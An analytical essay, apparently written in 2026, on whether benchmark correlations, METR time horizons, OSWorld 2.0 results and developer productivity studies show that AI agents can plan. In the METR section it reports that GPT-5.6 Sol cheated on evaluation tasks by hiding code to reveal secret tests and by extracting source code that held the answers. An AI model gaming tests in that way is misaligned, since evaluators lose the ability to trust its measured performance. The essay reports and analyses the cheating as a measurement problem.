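Models that do well at programming also tend to do well at other tasks. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* compared how 17 benchmarks rank the same models. The median rank correlation was 0.73, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation. Benchmarks from different categories, such as mathematics and coding, agreed almost as well (0.68) as benchmarks from the same category (0.79).

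Principal component analysis condenses such a pattern into a few numbers. The analyst rescales the benchmark scores to equal variance, then finds the weighted sum that varies most across models. If ten benchmarks all correlate with each other at 0.7, this sum weights them equally and captures (1 + 9 × 0.7)/10, or 73%, of the total variance. If they don't correlate at all, no weighted sum captures more than 10%. A large common factor therefore summarizes the correlations but adds no evidence about what causes them.

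In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component explained about half the variance, and all its weights were positive. SWE-bench Verified had a weight of 0.23, somewhat less than a test of graduate-level science (0.30). Few models had taken every benchmark, so Epoch AI filled the gaps with estimates from similar models, which may have made the scores look more alike than they are. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor explained 75% of the variance across 156 models and ten benchmarks, and interpreted this partly as a sign that many benchmarks measure the same thing. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes earlier analyses that settled on two or three factors.

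Epoch AI turns the common factor into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method, which estimates every model's capability and every benchmark's difficulty together. In the version that Epoch AI plots, the expected score is 1/(1 + e^(−s(C − D))), where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and s is how sharply scores rise with capability around that difficulty. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI fixed them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

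A common factor can appear even if no skill helps another. Among children aged five to fifteen, those with bigger feet have larger vocabularies, because both grow with age. Similarly, newer language models are usually trained with more computation, and their developers work on code, mathematics and science at the same time. Epoch AI warns that its correlations depend heavily on training compute and release date. One of its benchmarks covers models released from 2019 to 2025, and almost any test would rank models that far apart in the same order.

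Epoch AI calls the two possible explanations "deep" and "contingent". In the deep explanation, one underlying ability drives all the scores, so developers who improve it improve everything. The contingent explanation is that the abilities are separate, and the scores rise together because customers want all of them and developers pay to improve each. The analysis's second component, which was only borderline significant, slightly favours the contingent explanation. It separates models that are good at agentic work from those that are good at vision and mathematics, and Claude models take all the top places. Anthropic had concentrated on agentic coding, but this had not made Claude exceptional at advanced mathematics.

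The difference persisted in later models but shrank. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (May 2026) reports that recent Claude models still do better at software than their general index predicts, while Opus 4.6 and 4.7 are within a point of the prediction in mathematics. The scores don't show why the mathematics gap closed. If better coding closed it, the two abilities have more in common than they seemed to, but they are still separate if Anthropic closed it by training harder on mathematics.

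Epoch AI suggests testing the explanations with an uncontaminated benchmark that measures something unusual. ARC-AGI-3 was a fair candidate when it came out, and every leading model scored under 1% on it, regardless of coding skill. The index can account for such a result by rating the new test as very difficult. But the test is not very difficult for untrained people, and *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* argues more generally that tests like this don't fit on a single scale of difficulty. A common factor among models is therefore weak evidence that they have the kind of general ability people have.

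### Training on one subject, testing on others

Researchers can separate the explanations better by training a model further on only one subject, then comparing its scores on other subjects before and after that training.

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, did this with Qwen3-14B-Base, a raw language model with 14 billion weights, and a set of mathematics problems. They trained one copy by reinforcement learning, with a reward for correct final answers. They trained another to imitate worked solutions by a larger model. Both became far better at mathematics, but they differed elsewhere:

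| Test | Before | Reinforcement learning | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 13.0 | 55.7 | 52.0 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 42.6 | 57.7 | 55.9 |
| ACPBench (questions about planning) | 10.7 | 65.4 | 68.6 |
| HeadQA (medicine and health) | 37.6 | 40.2 | 34.8 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 |
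| HaluEval (recognising invented facts) | 35.7 | 40.7 | 2.3 |

Reinforcement learning on mathematics alone raised the programming score by 11 points and didn't lower the score on any of these tests, while imitation badly damaged several skills. Huan and colleagues attribute the difference to how far each method moved the model's internal representations. Reinforcement learning did move them least. But on general tasks such as following instructions, the distances were almost equal (36.9 and 38.2) and the scores were still far apart, so distance can't be the whole explanation.

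The gains also call for caution because a raw model may score below its ability, either by answering in the wrong format or by stopping before it finishes reasoning. Both methods raised the planning score more than sixfold, and it seems unlikely that mathematics problems taught the model so much about planning. Much of the increase may come from learning to work through a question and give a proper answer.

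Other experiments found less transfer. *Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 open models with their versions from before reinforcement learning. On average, the models gained 2.9 points in the subjects they had trained on and lost 3.2 points in others, but results varied widely between models. Eight of the 18 got worse even in the subjects they had trained on. Two models from the same family, both trained on code, gained 30 and 25 points in coding, but in other subjects the smaller one lost 23 points and the larger one gained 24.

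The results for each subject are more informative than the averages across subjects. Models trained only on code gained 9.5 points on code and 15.4 on mathematics, but there were only five such models, and three belong to one family. Models trained on code, mathematics or both lost an average of 0.3 points on questions about law, medicine, finance and fact-checking.

To avoid comparing models from different developers, Hu and colleagues then trained three copies of one small model, each on 40,000 problems from a single field. Training on mathematics helped with code, but training on code made the model significantly worse at the knowledge questions, and no copy improved significantly on the other two fields taken together. The model had 1.5 billion weights and had already learned to reason by imitating a larger one. It therefore had less to gain from learning to write out its steps, which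 may be why it shows less transfer than the raw model Huan and colleagues used. Both experiments are weak evidence about the largest commercial models, which train on many subjects at once.

Even transfer between code and mathematics is unreliable. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning on coding problems made its models worse at mathematics, while training on logic puzzles improved their mathematics but hurt their coding. *Enhancing the Code Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs via Consistency-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that training models to work out what a piece of code does raised their mathematics scores by up to 5.3 points on average. The effect may depend on the kind of training, since following a program line by line is more like doing a calculation than writing a program is.

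*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) casts doubt on whether the gains reflect new ability. It compares training on mathematics with training on ordinary chat requests, where a second model scores the quality of the answers. The chat training improved mathematics and code nearly as much as the mathematics training did, so much of the gain must be ability that the model already had but seldom used. Mathematics training did less to improve chat. Open-ended answers improved most when the training used open-ended requests and a model scored the answers, while automatic right-or-wrong rewards soon stopped helping. The models tested were small and answered without extended reasoning.

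Skill at one programming task does not always carry over to another. According to *Hybrid-Gym* (2026), training on short, self-contained scripts did little to help models repair bugs in whole projects. Training them to write documentation for such projects helped more, although that task involves no bugs. Navigating a large project seems to be a separate skill from writing a good function.

The best evidence here that skill carries over to new tasks comes from Mehta and colleagues, who trained Kimi K2.7 Code on whole projects. It was already a specialised coding model, so it had little to gain from learning to answer properly. After the training it did better on all six outside coding benchmarks. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests work at the command line, it rose from 67.4% to 82.0% in a harness it had never trained with. On SWE-Marathon, a set of very large projects, it went from solving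 one of 20 tasks to solving five. Neither that gain nor the 4.7-point gain on SWE-Bench Pro is statistically significant by itself, but the pooled result is.

The researchers also read pairs of attempts by the old and new versions. In one pair, the request listed 20 requirements. The old version met nearly all of them but put two functions in the wrong place, so it failed 16 of 137 tests. The new version put both in the right place. Another task was to write a program that unpacks compressed files, with no existing tool to check it against. The new version first wrote a program that compresses files, so that it could use the compressed files to test the unpacking program. Mehta and colleagues conclude that the model had learned a way of finishing work, more than new knowledge. That is plausible, but they concentrated on tasks where the new version succeeded and the old one had failed. Tasks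 where only the old version succeeded might have shown new bad habits.

Checking every requirement and testing one's own work would be as useful to an accountant as to a programmer. Mehta and colleagues did not test the model outside programming, so they can't say whether it now does these things in other work. They do cite their group's earlier experiment in the opposite direction, where training a model on office work without any software tasks raised its score on SWE-Bench Pro from 20.5% to 26.3%. Training an agent on code alone and then giving it the office work would test premise 4 more directly.

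## Long work tasks carried out by agents

Office work and large software projects take people hours or days and involve difficulties that short puzzles lack. *OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026), a test in which agents operate an ordinary desktop computer, includes a typical task in which the agent must submit an expense claim through an old web portal. It has to follow a tutorial, pick the right amount out of messy receipts, and trace the orders through an email account and a bank account. The claim also needs personal details that appear only in an earlier report. While the agent is working, a new email arrives that changes what it should claim. The records also contain an inconsistency that only the user can resolve.

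Unlike a Blocksworld task, the expense claim has an incomplete goal, hidden state and changing conditions, and the agent has to notice its own errors. Such a job seems to require planning, so success on long tasks would support premise 2 of the commercial argument. But an agent sees the result of each action before it chooses the next one, so it might finish a long job by trial and error, with little idea of what lies several steps ahead.

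### How METR computes a time horizon

METR measures how hard a task is by how long a skilled person takes to do it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. METR pays professionals to do each task as fast as they can. Most of the tasks are in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if three people finish in one, two and four hours, the length is two hours. For some tasks METR has only an estimate.
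2. An agent attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits a logistic curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the logarithm of the task's length.
4. The length at which the curve crosses 50% is the agent's 50% time horizon.

Suppose there are ten tasks of each length, which makes 60 attempts per length, and an invented agent gets these results:

| Human time | Successes in 60 attempts | Success rate | Odds of success |
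|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 48 | 80% | 4 to 1 |
| 1 hour | 40 | 67% | 2 to 1 |
| 2 hours | 30 | 50% | 1 to 1 |
| 4 hours | 20 | 33% | 1 to 2 |
| 8 hours | 12 | 20% | 1 to 4 |

Suppose an agent's 50% horizon is two hours, and its odds of success halve each time the task's length doubles. Its 80% horizon is then 30 minutes. A logistic curve like this gives odds of (h/t)^b, where h is the 50% horizon, t is the task's length and b is the steepness of the curve. An 80% success rate means odds of 4, so the 80% horizon is h divided by 4^(1/b). That is a quarter of the 50% horizon when b is 1, as in this example, and a sixteenth when b is 0.5. A 99% success rate means odds of 99, which this agent would reach only on tasks of about 73 seconds. METR does not report a 99% horizon, partly because measuring one would require many more tasks, and very short ones.

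A two-hour horizon means that the agent succeeds about half the time on tasks that take people two hours. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The success rate is an average, and the agent's chances vary from task to task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes in METR's first set of tasks. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

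That pattern is hard to reconcile with agents failing through random slips at a constant rate, as in LeCun's compounding-error formula. If each attempt at a task near the horizon had an independent 50% chance of success, all six attempts would turn out the same way on only about 3% of tasks, not the observed two thirds. Most outcomes must depend on something about the particular task, such as whether it required a technique that GPT-5 lacked.

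### From two hours to the end of the scale

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure and reported a 50% horizon of around 110 minutes for models such as o3, with the horizon doubling about every seven months since 2019. METR (2026) switched to a larger set of tasks in January and re-estimated 14 models. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, puts the horizon at about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 for Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. In May 2026, METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours". Taken at face value, the rise from o3 to Mythos is about three doublings in 13 months, though the two figures come from different sets of tasks.

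In January, Cotra, who works at METR, predicted that the best horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. In March she concluded that this forecast was much too low. She also warns against taking the 12 hours literally. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the set contains few very long tasks and the human times for those are more often guesses. When METR added Mythos, it also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so "at least 16 hours" means that Mythos had reached the limit of what those tasks can reliably measure.

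The time-horizon scale is also uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans need. Difficulty for the AI systems hardly rose between tasks that take humans about 2 minutes and tasks that take about 30. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. This distorts the early part of METR's curve most, since the leading models have had 50% horizons above 30 minutes since o3.

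A different problem arose when METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. The model cheated more often than any public model that METR had run in the same harness. In one case it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the task's secret tests, and in another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. The horizon depends on how METR counts these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
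|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not reported |

METR does not consider any of the three a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure may understate what the model can do, because it might have solved some of those tasks honestly if cheating had been impossible. METR believes the wording of the prompts can also change how often a model cheats. Leaving out the cheating attempts removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval runs from under two working days to more than five working years. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it didn't do and puts it far beyond the range the tasks can measure. METR relied instead on the general trend and on other scores that OpenAI had shared, and judged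 that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models.

Cheating is also odd evidence about planning, because breaking into a hidden test takes ingenuity and probably several deliberate steps, all toward a goal that nobody set.

METR extended its time horizon measurements in November with *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays reporting from MIT Technology Review, METR added tasks that take people far longer and tasks that are more open-ended, and found that some abilities are still improving exponentially. Models did worse on the open-ended tasks. When METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI systems, its staff found none of the designs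 useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

The older tasks could not have revealed this weakness because they are self-contained, come with clear instructions, and have results that a program can check. METR likens the human times to those of a new hire or a freelancer who knows nothing about the project, since people who know a code base well would often be faster. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when it judges their work as a whole instead of by automatic tests. A long horizon on these tasks shows that an agent can keep working through a clearly defined job, but it is little evidence of how the agent would handle incomplete goals or changing conditions.

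### Office work on a computer

*OSWorld 2.0*, released in June 2026, was designed to include those conditions. Its 108 tasks take a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours and cover fields from research and finance to video editing. Agents see the screen as a person would and can take up to 500 steps. In some tasks, they receive new messages partway through. In others, they can question a simulated user who knows only certain facts. At the end, a program checks the state of the computer against 27 checkpoints on average, and a language model judges the few results that a program can't.

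| Agent (highest reasoning effort, several actions per step) | Tasks fully completed | Average partial score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | about $72 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | 48.9% | about $34 |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% | about $26 |

The partial scores make the agents look closer to success than they were. Opus 4.8 passed about half the checkpoints on average, but much of that came from the tasks it completed, and it averaged about 43% on the rest. A half-finished expense claim isn't worth half as much as a finished one, so the first column matters more to a buyer, though the second is more useful to a researcher who wants to know where agents fail.

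The models also completed fewer of the longer tasks. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 completed 20% to 24% of the tasks that take people less than 45 minutes. No model in this comparison completed more than 10% of the tasks that take 137 to 163 minutes, and none completed any longer task. Yet leading models of the same year had time horizons of many hours by METR's measure. Length alone therefore doesn't determine how difficult a task is, and a horizon measured on software tasks can't be applied to office work.

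The agents' main problems were forgetting conditions they had read, missing messages that arrived partway through, guessing when they should have asked the user, and skipping the final check, rather than clicking or coding. They did worst when they had to infer unstated information, keep track of many items, reconcile conflicting records or react to changes. They spent less than 7% of their effort on recovering from errors and repairing them. That figure doesn't measure how many errors they noticed, but it shows that they hardly ever went through the kind of repair loop that coding agents use successfully, with tests and error messages.

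GPT-5.5 devoted 78% of its effort to code, programming interfaces and files rather than operating the screen. This worked well when the software had a clear underlying structure, but less well when a requirement appeared only on the screen. Programming skill therefore helps with office tasks to the extent that they can be turned into programming.

Newer models do better. When OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra in September, it reported that the model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, taking about 40 minutes a task, and that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7%, taking about 75 minutes. These are probably partial scores. GPT-5.5 had a partial score of 49.5% but fully completed only 13% of tasks, and a jump from 13% to 65.7% in one generation would be extraordinary. If they are partial scores, they show steady progress but not how many tasks the models finished.

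### Plans with missing tools and missing facts

A failed run on OSWorld 2.0 may come from a bad plan or from a good plan badly carried out. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates these causes by scoring only the plan. It has 4,209 cases from 22 fields. In some, a model must write the complete plan at the start, naming each tool it will use. In others, it sees the first part of a task, including what the tools returned, and chooses only the next one to three actions. Another language model judges whether each plan would work, so plans can be scored even when no PDDL description exists, but the scores depend on that model's judgment.

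All 12 models did better at choosing next actions than at writing whole plans, but the gap varied widely. GPT-4o got 57.6% of next actions and 19.5% of whole plans right, while GPT-5 got 77.4% of next actions and 74.5% of whole plans right. The two settings did not use identical tasks, but Sun and colleagues also found a gap on a matched set of 300.

Adding irrelevant tools that resembled the useful ones reduced GPT-5's success rate more when it had to plan the whole task in advance (from 77.3% to 55.4%) than when it chose only the next action (from 85.3% to 78.7%). A model that must choose every tool in advance has more chances to pick a wrong one and gets no error message when it does. When a tool broke partway through a task and a substitute was available, the best models switched to the substitute in more than three quarters of cases. Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 44%, and in another 24%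 it tried the broken tool again.

Many models had the most trouble with tasks that had no solution, where the right response was to refuse. Sun and colleagues created these tasks by taking solvable ones and adding contradictory requirements, deleting necessary facts, removing a tool or making an image inaccessible.

| Model | Refused: contradiction | Refused: missing facts | Refused: missing tool | Refused: missing image |
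|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80% | 40% | 75% | 89% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 65% | 43% | 65% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72% | 19% | 16% | 53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77% | 65% | 75% | 11% |

A model can see a contradiction in the text, but it notices a missing fact only if it works out what the plan will need later. That would explain why most of the models were better at noticing contradictions, and it fits their trouble with unsolvable formal tasks. But not all the results in the table fit this explanation. GPT-5 noticed missing images more often than contradictions, and Gemini 3 Pro nearly always overlooked them. Training to ask or refuse in particular situations probably matters too. These models date from 2025, so the percentages are out of date, but Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 were still guessing instead of asking in OSWorld 2.0.

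### Research work inside AI companies

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates how often agents completed its own researchers' tasks without help. Between March and October, success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The kind of work made as much difference as the length. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but at only 35% of those that involved launching one and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that agents remained weak at research judgement and at planning experiments, and that work that looked finished could contain mistakes that took people a lot of effort to correct.

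Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses such data to argue that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what agents can do. It puts the 80% horizon at about 16 minutes for OpenAI's real tasks, after allowing for ambiguous or impossible requests, and at nine minutes for Google's. On METR's chart, the 80% horizon was about four hours for Mythos Preview, and extrapolations for newer models go much higher.

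OpenAI's two October figures show why the 80% horizon can be so short. A logistic curve drawn through them, with each placed at the middle of its range on a logarithmic scale (2.8 and 5.7 hours), gives a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours and an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes. Two points are too few to fit a curve reliably, and Naam adjusted his data, so the exact agreement with his result is partly luck. But the curve is clearly shallow, so success rises only slowly as tasks get shorter, and even a short task can fail because it is messy.

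Part of the gap between 16 minutes and four hours comes from how task length is measured. METR times outsiders, and Naam notes that a specialist may need as little as a tenth of the time. The same job could count as two hours on METR's scale and 12 minutes on a company's. This tenfold difference would explain most of a fifteenfold gap, but not the thirtyfold gap Naam finds between OpenAI's data and the extrapolations. His figures are a good reason to distrust extrapolations, but they are also compatible with rapid progress, since OpenAI's success rate on the longer tasks nearly tripled in seven months.

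Completing a researcher's task is still different from doing research. In July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues reported in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that Claude Opus 4.8 agents had done all the engineering for two unpublished research questions, but the researchers who had originally worked on those questions rejected both results. The study is small, with two cases judged by the original researchers, but METR's staff reached a similar verdict on the evaluations that models designed for them. Both groups of agents could do the technical work but had trouble producing something that specialists considered worth having.

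### Foresight or trial and error

An agent uses foresight if it chooses an action because of what it predicts will happen several steps later. It uses trial and error if it acts, sees what happened and corrects itself. Most real work mixes the two, which matters because trial and error can look like planning to an observer.

Suppose an agent has a job of ten decisions with four options each, only one of them right. If it is tested after every decision and can undo wrong choices, it can finish by guessing in about 25 tries on average, and never needs more than 40. If it is tested only once, at the end, guessing has one chance in 1,048,576 of succeeding, though the job's length and correct plan are the same. A high success rate is therefore evidence that the agent knew what to choose only in the second case, because persistence is enough in the first.

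Success on long tasks probably requires planning in some functional sense. METR does not count a thousand one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task, because they could be split among a thousand workers. The parts of its long tasks depend on each other, so an agent has to keep track of the goal, put the work in a sensible order and remember what it has already tried. Real jobs also offer too many options at each step for pure guessing to work. METR observes that agents often write code in one go where people would write it bit by bit. This is not blind trial and error, although the agents may be recalling familiar code from memory.

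Sun and colleagues provide more direct evidence. They had three older models carry out tasks in two simulated environments, either directly or after writing a plan. Planning first helped in five of the six comparisons. Revising the plan after criticism helped in all six, by 3.4 to 5.5 percentage points in one environment and by 0.03 to 0.07 in reward in the other. The plans evidently affected what the models achieved, but the gains were modest, and the criticism came from a stronger model, Gemini 3 Pro.

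Some evidence also supports the other reading, that agents can complete long tasks without planning far ahead. METR's example of a typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals the next problem, so the agent can discover much of what to do as it works. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* attributes the growth in horizons mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes, along with better reasoning and use of tools. Agents that do well on software, where errors are easy to notice, did badly on the office tasks of OSWorld 2.0, where a wrong expense claim looks much like a right one. One of those agents noticed that about 398 megabytes of disk space remained but failed to use that fact in planning its next step. It downloaded 372 megabytes of audio files for a mixing job and ran out of space.

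Sun and colleagues conclude that current models are better at reacting to the latest result than at keeping several future actions consistent. Part of their evidence is that accuracy fell when models had to predict three actions instead of one. This is weak evidence on its own, because even a model that looks ahead well has more chances to make a mistake in three actions than in one. The comparison with whole plans is more informative, and in it GPT-5 did almost as well without feedback as with it. The conclusion fits GPT-4o much better than GPT-5.

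The most useful measurement would be to run the same agent on the same long tasks with different amounts of feedback. In one version it could run tests and undo its work freely, and in the other it would have to submit a complete plan or program without trying it. If the horizon dropped from 12 hours to 20 minutes without feedback, most of the agent's success would have come from trial and error. If it dropped only to six hours, the agent must have been predicting most of what would happen.

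*Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* reports an extreme case of working without feedback, in which Astra had to answer without writing out any reasoning and so could not try things or make notes. Its 50% horizon was probably between 15 and 40 minutes, so the model can work out a fair amount without retries. But the questions were puzzles and similar short problems, so the result can't safely be compared with results on METR's software tasks, and Astra came close to the top of the scale on both.

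Removing all feedback would be unfair on a task like the expense claim, because nobody can plan for the contents of an email that hasn't arrived. Making some steps irreversible would be a better test for such work. The agent could look at files and ask questions freely, but a payment, a deletion or a submitted form would be final. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues did something close to this when they ended an attempt at the first impossible action. Testing current reasoning models under a similar rule on tasks of several hours, and comparing them with people under the same rule, would show whether agents look ahead when a mistake can't be undone.

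## Productivity, adoption and revenue

Premise 3 of the commercial argument is that the planning comes from the model. In METR's tests and OSWorld 2.0, agents do the work almost alone, but company productivity figures measure people and models together. These figures therefore support the premise only if the model also helped to set the goal, divide the work or check the result.

### Randomised trials

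Developers who like AI tools may differ from those who don't, and they may use the tools only for tasks that suit AI. A randomised trial avoids both problems by choosing at random which tasks allow AI. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial that METR ran from February to June 2025. Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks from large open-source projects that they had worked on for five years on average. METR used a simulated coin flip to decide whether they could use AI on each task. When they could use AI, most chose the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

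Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers had expected AI to shorten the tasks by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had shortened them by 20%.

These results are now historical, because the models are long out of date. Becker and colleagues also warned that their results did not show AI to be useless in other settings. The developers already knew their projects well, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict standards. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) reported an earlier randomised trial of 96 engineers at Google. Those who used AI finished a set task about 21% faster than those who didn't, though the confidence interval was wide.

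The models had little planning to do in either trial. At Google, the researchers chose the task. In METR's trial, the developers chose the tasks and split any that would take more than two hours, and another developer usually reviewed the finished code. The slowdown in METR's trial therefore doesn't show whether the models could plan, and a speedup wouldn't have either.

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. In February, METR (2026) reported that tasks took 18% less time with AI for the ten developers who had also been in the first trial (confidence interval 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for the 47 new ones (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference in either group.

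METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to join because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of those who joined said they held back some tasks. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20. This had already happened on a smaller scale in the first trial, as a participant explains in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*.

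Leaving even one task out of a productivity trial can hide a large effect. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that take an hour each with or without AI, and a tenth that takes 20 hours without AI and two with it. AI cuts the total from 29 hours to 11, a saving of 62%. If the developer keeps the tenth task out of the trial, the measured saving is zero.

Agents also made time harder to measure, because developers often worked on something else while an agent was running. METR is considering several new designs. It could assign each developer to do all their tasks either with or without AI, which would stop them from holding back the tasks they dread. But it would be even harder to recruit people who might have to do everything without AI. Giving everyone the same fixed tasks would prevent developers from selecting tasks, but would make the study less realistic.

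### From code to released software

Observational studies have far more data but lack random assignment. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told them to double the number of pull requests merged per engineer within a year.

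The researchers compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, and subtracted the change among colleagues whose use of AI had stayed the same. If a developer went from 10 pull requests a month to 13 while those colleagues went from 10 to 11, the estimated gain from AI would be about 18% (13/11).

Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept growing with use. The company came close to its target in April 2026, the tenth month. The added pull requests were larger than before, so developers did not raise output just by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. Because the developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, He and colleagues are not confident about the exact size of the effect, though they are confident that AI raised output.

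The technology officer set the numerical target, but the study does not measure who chose the features or divided the work between developer and agent. The gradual growth of the gain could mean that people learned to write better instructions and split up the work better, in which case part of the gain would come from human planning. The growth could also come from better models, three of which appeared during the study, and He and colleagues could not separate their effects. The gain was concentrated in newer projects and barely present in old ones. That fits METR's first trial, in which the projects were mature.

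Checking moved from people to software. The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled, automated reviews soon covered more of them than human reviews did, and people increasingly approved changes without comment. The share of changes that the company later reversed stayed flat, as did the number of fixes after merging, so light human review doesn't seem to have let in many more faults, at least of the kind that show up within months. This is some evidence for premise 3, because the developers can't have corrected most of the code in review if they hardly commented on it. They may have corrected it earlier, while working with the agent.

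Human review remains more common in open projects related to AI. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 2,135 of these projects and found that people other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of the pull requests without traces of AI. The rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for pull requests with traces of AI, but this gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor. A few people who submit a lot of AI-written code with little review may therefore account for the gap.

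AI tools have increased the amount of code developers write more than the amount of software they release. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) uses data on more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub. It matches users of AI tools with similar developers and compares their commits (saved changes to a project). Code autocompletion raised commits by 40%, interactive agents brought the total gain to 140%, and autonomous agents brought it to 180%. Releases, the versions published for users, rose by only 30%. Four large app marketplaces gained a moderate number of new apps, but total app use did not increase.

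Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to human bottlenecks. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which measures how easily one can replace the other. At zero, neither can replace the other, just as extra wheels make no more bicycles without extra frames.

A standard formula shows how much a value of 0.25 limits output. If AI effort A and human effort H count equally and both start at 1, output is (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3). Raising A to 2.8, to match the 180% rise in commits, increases output by 24%. Even unlimited AI effort would increase it by only 26% if human effort stayed the same. The equal weights are only illustrative, but the result is not far from the 30% that Demirer and colleagues measured.

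These bottlenecks suggest that people still do much of the deciding and checking, which counts against premise 3. They don't show that the models couldn't do this work, since a firm may leave it to people because of liability or habit. The flat figure for app use is even weaker evidence about ability, because people have only so many hours a day to use apps, however good the new ones are.

The share of code that AI writes is an even poorer guide to productivity. *Data from: Who is using AI to code?* (2026) covers 160,000 developers. It estimates that AI writes 29% of new Python functions in the United States, and that this raised quarterly output, measured in code contributions, by 3.6%. Some of the AI-written functions must have replaced code that people would otherwise have written.

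### What staff and managers report

Surveys cover more kinds of work but depend on people's own estimates. In a survey METR (2026) reported in May, the median respondent estimated a threefold gain in speed from AI. Median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become were lower, at 1.4 to 2 times. The gap would make sense if people use some of the time they save on tasks they would not otherwise have thought worth doing.

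METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR suspects they were influenced by its earlier finding that developers can believe they are faster when they are slower. If so, the other groups may be too optimistic. The survey therefore shows that people find the tools valuable, but it is weak evidence of how much value they provide.

The consulting firm McKinsey surveyed companies from 4 May to 8 June about their use of AI for *The state of AI in 2026* (2026). Among firms with revenue above $1 billion, 40% had moved beyond trials of agents and were scaling them. Eight in ten respondents said AI had made them more productive, but only 37% said it had contributed to their organisation's earnings before interest and taxes, about the same share as a year before.

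An employee can work faster without raising the employer's earnings, for example if the time saved goes into work that nobody pays for, or if competition forces the firm to pass the savings on to customers. The tools also cost money, and FM magazine's *Companies’ financial value from AI holds firm in 2026* (2026) reports that operating costs are holding back AI use at several companies.

These survey answers don't show whether people or agents planned the work. A manager who reports that the firm is "scaling agents" could mean that an agent sorts email by fixed rules, or that it runs a project for a week.

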